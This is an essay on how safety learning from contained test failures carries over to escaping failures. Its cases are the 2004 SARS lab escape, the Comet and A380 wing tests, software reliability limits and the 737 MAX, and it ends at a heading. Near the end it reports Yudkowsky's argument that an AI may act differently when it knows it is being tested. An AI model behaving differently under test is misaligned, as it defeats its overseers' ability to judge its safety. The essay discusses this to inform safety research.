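# How Safety Arguments Transfer From Fields Where Test Failures Stay Contained to Fields Where They Can Escape, and to Advanced AI

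## Learning from failed tests, and when a failure stays inside the test

Engineers make most machines safe by testing them, watching how they fail and correcting the design. When a wing breaks on a test rig, nobody is harmed, and the engineers can find the weak part and build a stronger wing. But if an infected researcher leaves a laboratory, the virus can keep spreading until somebody notices and stops it.

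Such an escape happened in Beijing in the spring of 2004. The virus causes SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a lung disease that had killed nearly 800 people in the previous year's epidemic. In April 2004, the World Health Organization (WHO) listed nine cases in its *Disease Outbreak News*. Two of the patients, including the earliest case, were researchers at the National Institute of Virology. By then, nearly 700 people in the city were in isolation or quarantine. How much of the engineer's way of learning carries over from wings to viruses, and from either to artificial intelligence (AI), depends on how the three differ.

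### The loop and what each step needs

The iterative method means making something safe by repeatedly building it, testing it, and finding and correcting its failures. Developers of defence systems call this "test-analyze-fix-test", the name used in the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). Governments do something similar with rules. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies, describes the classic sequence: set a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the bad ones, then observe and correct again.

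One of their examples shows the loop at its best. In the 1870s, American beekeepers began to lose bees soon after farmers started using the first mineral insecticides. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in a net and sprayed it in the usual way, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, farm advisers were telling orchardists to wait until the blossom was over before spraying, and the orchardists quickly complied because they needed the bees.

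A round like this can improve something only if a failure happens, somebody sees it, and the people who would run the next round survive it, understand what went wrong, and have some way to correct it. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the others are met.

A failure may not occur during testing. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) retells the best guess about the cause, which is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. A vacuum chamber on Earth can reproduce many of the conditions in space, but not eleven months of weightlessness.

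A failure can also go unnoticed for a long time. According to Morone and Woodhouse, persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to build up, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Even when people see a result, they may not understand what caused it. If a police force puts more officers in the subway and crime then falls, the cause may be the officers, the economy or the weather. A force that wrongly credits the officers will take a useless tactic to the next city district.

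The means of correcting a failure can also fail. In November 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years, to preserve its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the lander's antenna. The mistake was small, but it destroyed the only channel through which anyone could have repaired it. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that a built-in means of repair does not make a distant probe as easy to fix as a car in a garage.

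The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse say trial and error requires that the effects of errors be bearably mild and that intelligible feedback arrive fairly promptly. They treat both requirements as matters of degree, and their findings support this. They had expected trial and error to be hopeless for toxic chemicals, where feedback is slow and mistakes can be grave. But they found that delayed feedback on pesticides had slowed learning without preventing it, and that the average American consumer was probably safer from pesticides in the 1980s than in the 1960s. This is evidence that trial and error can work under poor conditions, but it comes from hazards that turned out to be survivable. Morone and Woodhouse themselves say the ecosystem had been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected.

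Many of the early insecticides contained arsenic, which built up in the soil of those same orchards. A few early tests of its effect on soil were worrying, but more reassuring tests got the publicity, and farmers could see at once that their harvests were larger. By the 1920s some orchard soils held as much as 600 parts of arsenic per million, over forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. The residue was still spoiling rice crops in parts of the Mississippi Valley when Morone and Woodhouse wrote. The same technology thus caused one failure that farmers corrected within about twenty years, and soil contamination that remained after those farmers were gone.

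People can also improve the conditions for learning, which is the main practical advice in *Averting Catastrophe*. Where errors would be severe, it recommends protecting against the consequences before proceeding by trial and error. Where feedback is slow, it recommends running several attempts at once, as the Manhattan Project did when it pursued several ways of enriching uranium because it could not wait for one to fail before starting the next. Even in the fields best suited to trial and error, however, learning from failed tests still depends on good design. The National Research Council calls "testing reliability in" inefficient and ineffective compared with designing for reliability from the start, since failures that surface late in development are expensive to fix.

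### Contained failures and escaping failures

A contained failure is a test failure whose harm stays within limits fixed before the test. The broken wing and the dead bees under the net are both examples. An escaping failure is a test failure whose harm can continue or grow outside the test site. "Test" here includes any experiment, even laboratory work that nobody thinks of as a safety test. The Beijing outbreak ended after a handful of cases, but it was still an escaping failure because nothing about the laboratory limited in advance how many people could be infected.

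Containment is the set of barriers and procedures meant to keep a failure inside the test, such as the cage around a rig, a sealed cabinet, or the rule that a feverish laboratory worker reports to a doctor. Morone and Woodhouse call containment the ideal solution because it removes the potential for catastrophe and leaves people free to make mistakes, but they add that it is usually not feasible. Nobody can contain a gas that mixes into the whole atmosphere or a chemical that millions of households use.

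Correction time is the time from the start of a failure until someone has noticed it and stopped or repaired it. In the Beijing SARS outbreak, the first patient, a 26-year-old woman, fell ill in late March after two weeks in the laboratory. Her mother, who had been with her since 31 March, developed a fever on 8 April and went into hospital with what doctors treated as viral pneumonia. The mother died on 19 April, according to CIDRAP News' *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004), and a second researcher had fallen ill two days earlier. The first press reports of suspected SARS in Beijing date from around 22 April. On 18 May, more than three weeks after the last patient entered isolation, WHO judged the chain of transmission broken, as CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004) reported. The correction time was therefore about a month, or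 somewhat more if counted from the infection rather than the first fever.

A month was short enough partly because of how SARS spreads. WHO explained that people with SARS do not infect others before they have symptoms and that the incubation period rarely exceeds ten days, so health workers who isolate the sick and trace their contacts can get ahead of the disease. If the virus had spread before symptoms appeared, the same month would probably have done far more harm. Stopping the outbreak did not complete the work of learning from it, because in mid-May the investigators still could not say how the researchers had caught the virus.

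A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, such as test results, to the claim that something is safe enough to use. For example, engineers might argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because a test wing carried more than the heaviest load it will meet in service, and the production wings are like the test wing. Most of the risk in such an argument comes from assuming that what was tested is like what will be used. The test-use gap is the set of differences between test conditions and the conditions of real use. In machine learning it is usually called distribution shift, because the data a system meets in use differ from the data used to train or test it. NASA faced such a gap with Mars Observer, although it knew the physics and had flown probes before.

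### Seven questions for every case

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Van de Poel (2015) treats every new technology as an experiment on society and sets sixteen conditions for conducting it responsibly. They include monitoring, the ability and willingness to stop, containment as far as is reasonable, gradual scaling up, and harm that is reversible or at least compensated. His conditions concern whether an experiment is morally acceptable, so they also cover consent and fairness. Seven questions cover most of the narrower issue of whether people can learn from a failure and live with it.

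1. How much can one failed test cost? The loss that counts is the loss to whoever must make the next attempt. Mars Observer cost $813 million, which was a calamity for the people who had staked their careers on it, but other people could still build other probes.

2. Does the harm grow by itself? A breaking wing does its damage once. If each infected person infects $R$ others on average, a single case leads to $R^n$ new cases in the $n$th round. With $R = 2$ the tenth round alone has 1,024 people in it; with $R = 0.5$ the whole outbreak comes to about two cases, counting the first. A failure that grows has no fixed price, because the price depends on when somebody stops it.

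3. Is it noticed and stopped in time? Correction time means little until one compares it with the speed of the harm. A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay recasts the whole subject in these terms: disaster comes when a system drifts off course faster than its controller can bring it back. One of the essay's own examples fits well. French commanders before 1940 reckoned that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, and that French troops could take up positions in that time. The Germans were faster than that.

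4. Can it be undone? Some polluted groundwater takes centuries to recover, and an extinct species does not come back. There is a social version of the problem as well, which van de Poel takes from David Collingridge, who called it the control dilemma: while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, society may depend on it too heavily to change it.

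5. Does the test resemble use? Toxicologists dose animals and assume that people react in much the same way. Sometimes the step from test to use holds up. In the early 1950s engineers feared that boiling water would make nuclear reactors unstable, let it boil in small experimental reactors, found that it did not, and went on to design large ones on that principle.

6. Does a theory predict the danger from safe measurements? If it does, nobody has to suffer the failure to learn of it. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing fluorocarbons because atmospheric scientists had calculated that the gases would thin the ozone layer, at a time when there was no direct evidence of harm. The theory has to be sharp enough to act on, though. Estimates of global warming ran from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and Morone and Woodhouse complained that a great burst of research between 1979 and 1985 had barely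 narrowed the range.

7. Does the tested thing react to being tested? Metal does not. Insects do, in a sense: houseflies in Sweden were resistant to DDT by 1946, two years after its introduction there, because the spray killed the flies it worked on and left the others to breed. No fly knew about the spraying programme. A person can know that a test is under way and behave accordingly, and so lending someone ten dollars reveals little about whether to trust them with a billion (the comparison is Yudkowsky's).

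All seven come up in a dispute about advanced AI, meaning AI systems able to cause very large harm through their own actions if their aims are wrong. One side expects ordinary trial and error to solve much of the problem of making such systems safe. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, argues that researchers can learn a lot about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their makers intend, from experiments and failures on systems that are not yet dangerous. He adds that small-scale models of the failures already exist. The other side holds that the most important failures are ones nobody could survive or that would stay hidden until too late. Yudkowsky argues that every survivable experiment uses an AI too weak to kill its testers, that the AI will know this if it reasons correctly, and that the very thing that makes the experiment safe therefore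 makes it different from the dangerous case. Both men accept that there will be a first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI system able to prevent any later correction, and Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that earlier systems teach nothing. They disagree about how much of what people learn before that point will still hold after it.

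## Aircraft and buildings tested until they break

Aircraft structures suit the iterative method about as well as anything does. Yet the de Havilland Comet airliner passed a fully contained test by a wide margin only a few months before aircraft of the same design broke up in the air. Containment therefore cannot be the only reason testing usually works in this field.

### How strong a wing has to be

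Engineers start from the limit load, the largest load they expect the aircraft to meet in service. American rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), then apply a factor of safety of 1.5, which gives the ultimate load:

$$L_{\text{ultimate}} = 1.5 \times L_{\text{limit}}$$

At limit load the wing may bend a long way, but it must spring back without harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may stay bent, as long as it holds for three seconds. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380* (Sieker, 2012) gives the limit for a pull-up with the flaps retracted as 2.5 times the load of level flight, so the wing must withstand 3.75 times the level-flight load.

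The safety factor is normally 1.5 whether engineers understand a design thoroughly or only fairly well. It allows for a gust stronger than any on record, or for metal slightly weaker than its specification, but not for much ignorance about the loads themselves. The same rules therefore require manufacturers to check their load calculations against measurements in flight unless they can show that the method is reliable.

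Boeing tested the strength of its 777 on the second aircraft off the assembly line. A computer-controlled rig pulled on each wing with half a million pounds of force, according to Boeing's *777 Full Scale Static Testing, January 1995*. Engineers normally raise the load in steps. When Boeing tested a wing box (the main load-bearing part of a wing) for the later 787, it raised the load by 10% at a time to 130% of limit load, then increased it steadily until the structure failed, FlightGlobal reported.

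During these tests, engineers read strain gauges, small patches glued to the structure whose electrical resistance changes as the material under them stretches. Strain is the stretch divided by the original length. When Airbus tested the wing of its A350 in December 2013, it monitored more than ten thousand measurement channels in real time while the wingtip moved by over five metres (Fredericks, 2014, *A350 XWB passes ultimate load wing test*).

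The engineers' computer model predicts the strain at each gauge for each load. If a gauge reads a fifth too high at half the limit load, the model is wrong at that spot, and the engineers know it long before anything breaks. One test to destruction therefore includes thousands of small tests of the model, and a wing can survive its ultimate load without passing. Boeing loaded a complete 787 to 150% of the limit load on 28 March 2010 but announced success only on 7 April, after analysing the readings. The location of a break is also evidence. The 787 wing box failed where Boeing's engineers had expected, which supports their model better than the breaking load alone, since two errors can cancel and still give the right load.

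### The 777 wing and the A380 wing

The 777's wings broke at 154% of limit load, according to Boeing's *Ultimate Load Test of 777 Wing, 1995*. That is less than 3% above the requirement, and good calculation ought to produce a wing that fails just past it. A wing that held to 200% would need extra metal, which the aircraft would have to carry on every flight.

The test wing of the Airbus A380, the largest airliner ever built, broke before reaching ultimate load, which is 150% of limit load. It had already carried limit load without trouble. In one limit-load trial, FlightGlobal reported, Airbus held the load for about 45 minutes while engineers worked the spoilers and ailerons, the moving surfaces on the wing. In February 2006 Airbus raised the load towards ultimate load, and the wing broke at about 145%, between the inner and outer engines, after bending by more than 24 feet, according to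 AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*. A break at 145% is 3.3% short of ultimate load. Airbus's head of engineering, Alain Garcia, put the break between 145% and 150%, according to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*.

Airbus said the wing needed "refinements" at certain points but no redesign. The company had obvious reasons to say so, and AVweb's *Airbus Says A380 Wing Failure No Big Deal* described the company as downplaying the result. But before the design could be certified, Airbus engineers had to review the failure with engineers from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and settle what to change. Meanwhile, another A380 flew to an air show in Singapore, which was reasonable because the test wing had already withstood the worst load anyone expected in flight. Both agencies certified the aircraft that December.

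A wing can fail its official test and still lead to an approved design without anybody breaking a second one. This was possible because the engineers knew the load at which the wing broke and where it broke, and they had strain readings from the whole structure up to that moment. The broken part had to carry about 3.4% more than it had carried ($1.5/1.45 \approx 1.034$). Stress is force divided by the area of material that bears it, so an engineer can work out roughly how much metal to add at that spot and check the calculation against the readings from the same test. American rules accept analysis as proof of strength where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. If the wing had broken at 90%, or in a place where the model showed low stress, this argument would have failed, because the error would have been in the theory that the engineers needed for the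 repair.

A test of this kind shows how much a new wing can carry once, but very little about wear. Airbus also ran a long test of repeated loads on an A380 airframe, which aged it faster than the fleet, as intended. The test found cracks in the front spar, one of the main beams of the wing. EASA's *Wings* (2012), a safety directive, required airlines to inspect and repair that spar on their own aircraft.

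### The Comet

Metal that carries a load easily can still break if the load comes and goes thousands of times. Engineers call this fatigue. In 1950 they knew a good deal about fatigue in engines and were beginning to worry about it in wings, but few worried about it in cabins.

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time. To keep passengers comfortable, the cabin had to hold air at 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) above the outside pressure, about 50% more than usual. The cabin's skin therefore stretched and relaxed once on every flight.

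The rules of the day required a cabin to withstand $1\tfrac{1}{3}P$ without permanent deformation, where $P$ is that working pressure, and to have a design strength of $2P$. De Havilland designed for $2\tfrac{1}{2}P$ and tested two large sections of cabin to $2P$, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The firm went so far beyond the rules because its engineers believed that a cabin which survived $2P$ undamaged would never fail from fatigue at $P$. The Air Registration Board, which examined aircraft for the government, believed the same. Before the Comet entered service, the firm also pressurised the front section about 2,000 times to slightly more than $P$, but only to check that it was sound as a pressure vessel.

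De Havilland began the real fatigue test in July 1953, fourteen months after the Comet first carried passengers. By then British officials had become uneasy about cabins and were drafting a rule that would require 15,000 repeated loadings. De Havilland took the same front section and pumped it up to $P$ about 16,000 more times. The test ended in September, after 18,000 cycles in all, when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. Everyone concerned took the result as proof of an ample margin, since the firm expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in ten years and none had yet made many more than 800.

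On 10 January 1954 a Comet that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee reviewed the possible causes. It considered fatigue, but mainly in the wing. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer still thought the 18,000 test cycles removed any doubt about the cabin. The committee settled on fire as the most likely cause, engineers modified everything they could think of, and Comets resumed passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples and killed 21 people. The test had misled people twice, first about the fleet's safety and then about where to look for the cause of the first accident.

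### The tank at Farnborough

The government then grounded the Comet and gave the problem to Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough. Ten days after the second accident, Hall decided to test the whole cabin of a Comet that had been in airline service. His staff built a 112-foot-long tank around it. Learning on Screen preserves the newsreel description of the tank. They filled the tank and the cabin with water at the same time, so that the weight of the water inside would not distort the structure, and then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure.

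If the staff had pressurized the cabin with air, it would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb when it failed, destroying the evidence of where the failure began. Water hardly compresses, so the cabin would only split, and the staff could find the origin, repair the skin and continue testing. In this case, containing the failure protected people and also improved the information from the test.

Each simulated flight combined one cycle of pressure with bending loads on the wings to imitate gusts. The aircraft had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service. After 1,830 more in the tank, 3,060 in all, the cabin tore open from the corner of a window. Algae in the water had stained part of the crack, which showed that it had lasted through several cycles before it spread rapidly. The tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other loads, so the test somewhat overstated the aircraft's life.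 Percy Walker, the head of Farnborough's structures department, thought 3,060 might correspond to about 2,500 flights in practice.

The wreckage was consistent with the result of the tank test. That August, searchers off Elba recovered a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. The cabin had first split there, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole by the corner of one window.

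### Why the earlier test was wrong by a factor of six

Hall's staff then put strain gauges around the windows. The readings implied a stress of about 43,000 psi at the edge of the skin under normal pressure ($P$), and the metal broke at about 65,000. De Havilland's own figure had been 28,000, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin and so missed the peak at the edge. The firm at first distrusted the higher figure, with good reason. If the stress was 43,000 at $P$, it should have been 86,000 at $2P$, well beyond what the metal could bear, yet the test section had survived $2P$.

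The way out is that this metal stretches before it breaks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it starts to stretch for good at 60,000 psi. At $2P$ the metal at the corner reaches 60,000 and then gives way a little, so the stress never climbs to 86,000, while the skin around it remains elastic. When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched patch, which is now slightly too big for its place. The stress at the corner falls by the full 86,000:

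$$60{,}000 - 86{,}000 = -26{,}000 \text{ psi}$$

The minus sign means compression. On the next cycle at $P$ the stress rises by 43,000 psi, from $-26{,}000$ to only 17,000 psi. Fatigue cracks grow mainly when tension pulls them open, so a corner with this history lasts much longer than a new one. This sum simplifies how real metal behaves, but the court's expert advisers described the same process, and the court accepted it as at least a partial explanation.

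De Havilland had pressurized its test section to $2P$ twice before the fatigue test. No passenger-carrying Comet had ever been pressurized to that level, and the Comet tested in the tank had never exceeded $1\tfrac{1}{3}P$. This loading showed that the cabin was strong, but it also made the test section more resistant to fatigue than the production aircraft. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this effect cold-working and regards the reuse of the specimen as the decisive mistake.

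Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that earlier loading might lengthen the specimen's life, but had judged that 18,000 cycles left enough margin anyway. The mistake was mainly about how large this effect was. The court thought his judgment reasonable for the time, and perhaps it was, but he had no measurement or calculation from which he could tell whether the error was a tenth or a factor of six.

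The test had two further weaknesses unrelated to the heavy loading. First, the test section was an incomplete piece of cabin closed by a stiff bulkhead, which was close enough to the windows to alter the stresses there. Nobody could say whether it raised or lowered them. Second, only one specimen was tested. Cabins built from the same drawings differ in small ways, and when stresses are high the longest-lived may last at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. At that ratio, even if a cabin that had never been heavily loaded lasted 18,000 cycles, another built from the same drawings could have failed at 2,000.

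This spread also mattered to the verdict. Walter Tye, the chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, thought it improbable that two Comets would both fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was typical. Walker replied, in effect, that nobody knew what was typical, since 900, 1,290 and 3,060 lie within a range of just over three to one, which is not unusual for identical structures under high stress. Tye could not name a cause that the investigators had overlooked, and the court decided that the cause was fatigue. The Naples aircraft lay too deep for much of it to be salvaged, so the case for fatigue there rests mostly on its similarity to the other Comet.

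De Havilland had no good estimate of the stress where the cabin would crack. The firm deliberately omitted one because its engineers did not trust any available method of calculating the peak stress and thought tests were more reliable. But the number of cycles one specimen lasts is hard to interpret without some idea of why it lasted that long. A few strain gauges near the window corners of a new cabin would probably have revealed the problem at the first pressurisation, before any crack appeared. The court did not blame the firm for the omission, but it recommended both calculation and the wide use of strain gauges in future.

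The correction was otherwise quick and thorough. The Air Registration Board said it would require two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. According to the FAA, a 1956 British rule required the fatigue test to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. De Havilland planned thicker skin and redesigned windows, and the Comet returned to airline service in 1958. Manufacturers still use a separate airframe for fatigue tests. Boeing built one for the 777 and put it through 120,000 simulated flights, equivalent to 60 years of service, between January 1995 and March 1997 (Boeing 1997).

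Designers also began to rely less on predictions of how long parts would last. The Comet was a "safe-life" design, meaning its parts were supposed to last for a set number of flights. Boeing and others gave their early jets spare load paths and features to stop cracks from spreading. Current rules combine the two approaches and require a cracked structure to stay safe until its next scheduled inspection. In the terms used earlier for SARS, the engineers slowed the failure until it took longer than the correction time.

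### Buildings

Engineers rarely test a whole building until it breaks, because most buildings are one of a kind and their owners need to use them. Designers rely on building codes, calculations and tests of samples such as a wall panel or a joint, so the first full test of the building is an earthquake.

The tallest exception so far is a ten-storey timber tower that engineers shook at the University of California San Diego in 2023. Pei, Ryan and colleagues describe the test in *Shake-Table Testing of a Full-Scale 10-Story Resilient Mass Timber Building*. The building stood 34 metres high on a shake table, a platform that reproduces recorded ground motions. Its wooden walls can rock on their base, and long steel rods under tension pull them upright again. Others had tested such walls individually, and Pei had tested them in a two-storey building in 2017, but nobody had shaken a tall building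 that depended on them.

The team designed the tower for Seattle and put it through 88 simulated earthquakes in three weeks. The earthquakes ranged from shaking that Seattle can expect about every 43 years to the strongest that designers consider under American codes. More than 700 sensor channels recorded the response, and the team compared the important readings with its simulations as testing went on, partly to keep the tests safe. In the strongest shaking, the largest drift (a storey's sideways lean as a share of its height) averaged about 2%, close to the design target, and never exceeded 2.4%. Afterwards the tower stood straight, with no visible structural damage and only repairable damage to parts such as plasterboard and handrails.

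Some predictions matched the measurements much better than others. The team's detailed model predicted that one full sway of the building would take 1.74 seconds, which agreed fairly well with the first measurements. A simplified formula in the American standard predicted 0.69 seconds. Another simplified procedure, which the team had used for the preliminary design, put the sideways force at the base at 8.3% of the building's weight, but the largest measured force was 28%. Pei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the building's more complicated ways of swaying, which the simple procedure leaves out, and note that the highest value came from an earthquake of the most severe class. The tower did well because its designers went on to do a detailed analysis, and they would have understood its behavior much less well from the simple formulas alone.

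The team planned to pass the tower on to other researchers, so they did not break it. The test showed that the structure could survive the worst earthquake in the code, but not how much more it could withstand. Each floor was also only 84 square metres, to fit the table, and a wider building may twist in ways that this one did not.

### What these engineers have besides containment

Engineers can estimate the loads that aircraft and buildings will face. A valve on the Comet kept the cabin pressure from rising above 8.5 psi, so de Havilland knew the main load on the skin almost exactly. Earthquakes are much less certain, but seismologists can say how often shaking of a given strength should occur in Seattle. The loads also don't adapt to exploit weaknesses in the design, and a wing can't behave differently because it is on a test rig.

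Engineers can also measure a margin on the same scale as the requirement. The A380 wing reached 145% where it needed 150%, so everyone could agree on how far it had fallen short. But a margin covers only the quantity measured. The Comet's cabin had a larger pressure margin than any rule required, but that did not increase the number of flights it could survive. Testing a handful of specimens also doesn't reveal very rare failures, so manufacturers have to address those with written arguments.

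Comparing the two aircraft shows why the theory matters. Airbus failed its test, but it had a model good enough to explain the failure and calculate the repair. De Havilland got a result far better than it needed, but could not explain it in a way that would have held for a different cabin. The tests were equally well contained. They differed in whether the engineers could explain why the specimen had lasted as long as it did, and whether that explanation also applied to the aircraft they were about to fly.

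## Written safety arguments: the Boeing 737 MAX, the Nimrod and AI

Engineers can break one wing to learn how strong others of the same design are, but no similar test can tell them whether a flight computer will fail less than once in a billion hours. That is roughly the limit American guidance sets for catastrophic failures of airliner systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not think the limit unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies about a hundred million hours in thirty years, so a system that just met the limit would have about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in that time, and every airliner has many such systems.

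### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Testers who have seen no failures can ask how high the rate could be before such a lucky run would happen less than one time in twenty:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

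After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 333 hours, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound. Lowering that bound to one failure per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not nearly enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

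Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each showed up only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to rule that out is to restart the count of failure-free hours.

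Aircraft engineers avoid a similar wait by overloading the wing. This rarely works for software, which usually fails on a particular combination of inputs rather than when a measurable stress gets too high.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that much faster computers now let developers simulate far more hours of operation. The main doubt then becomes whether the simulator resembles the world and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

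### Analysis, redundancy and service records

Engineers therefore combine tests with other kinds of evidence, such as redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each wrong on one input in a million, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input per second, this is about one failure in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as 1%.

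John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Confirming independence is even harder when the versions are reliable. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. The testers could then easily believe that the system is about 300 times more reliable than it is.

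A good service record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If ten products built with the same development method have all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target. Mathematical analysis can prove that a design has some property, but the proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

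Regulators have dealt with this in different ways. The guidelines for airliner software set no numerical error rate, because their drafters found no reliable way to check one, and call for good development practice instead. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that his agency could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. British nuclear guidance assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, which pushes designers towards adding a separate backup. Testers can check a rate like that with only about 30,000 trials without a failure.

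### A small safety case

A safety case is a written, structured safety argument with its evidence, made for one system in one setting. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that obeying design rules was enough, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recount. An invented case for a workshop oven could look like this:

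| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One oven, drying clean metal parts, with a yearly inspection |
| Claim | It will overheat dangerously no more than once in 10,000 years |
| Argument | Overheating takes two failures: the controller leaves the heater on, and a separate cut-out fails to switch it off. No single fault can disable both |
| Evidence | Thirty identical ovens ran for a year each with no controller failure. The cut-out worked in 3,000 trials out of 3,000. An inspector checked that the two share no sensor, switch or power supply |

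By the $3/n$ rule, the controller fails at most once in ten years ($3/30$) and the cut-out at most once in 1,000 demands ($3/3{,}000$). Multiplying the two gives at most one accident in 10,000 years. To show this by running complete ovens, the workshop would need 30,000 oven-years without an accident. The argument saves nearly all of that testing, but only if the inspector is right that the two devices fail independently. If both read the same thermometer and it sticks at "cold", the oven overheats however well the cut-out did in its trials. The case also does not mention that if somebody dries parts still wet with solvent, the vapour may catch fire at the normal temperature.

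### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's argument for the 737 MAX had a weakness like the shared thermometer. The aircraft carried new software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly.

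Boeing assumed that pilots would take an MCAS error for a runaway stabiliser, a familiar emergency in which a motor drives the small wing at the tail towards its limit. The FAA, the US regulator, presumed in its guidance that pilots would recognise and deal with that emergency within four seconds. Boeing therefore did not rate an MCAS error as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. The safety argument relied on pilots to stop the fault, as the oven's relied on its cut-out, so it needed a good estimate of how often they would succeed.

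Boeing had some evidence on this point from 2012, when it tested how two test pilots responded to the failure in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should classify the failure as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, judge Boeing and the FAA harshly but rely largely on Boeing's own emails and minutes. They found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the second pilot's slow reaction.

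Boeing then changed the design without changing the safety argument. In March 2016 it let MCAS act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Boeing had already finished its analysis of single and multiple failures and did not repeat the analysis. That June a test pilot noticed MCAS undoing his corrections. An engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down at once. The participants in a review meeting decided that Boeing did not need to redesign for this failure or run more flight tests.

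The simulator trials also differed from real flights. A bad sensor sets off several alarms, some of which seem unrelated to the stabiliser. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had not examined how these alarms would affect a crew's response. An international review found no studies to support the FAA's figures for how fast pilots react.

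Boeing knew how to build a safer version of MCAS. The one on its KC-46 military tanker used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. Boeing also stood to lose money if MAX pilots needed much new training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not fly the MAX and the previous model interchangeably.

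On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. One of its sensors, a refurbished part, was off by 21 degrees. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll to 346.

### Why the first crash did not prevent the second

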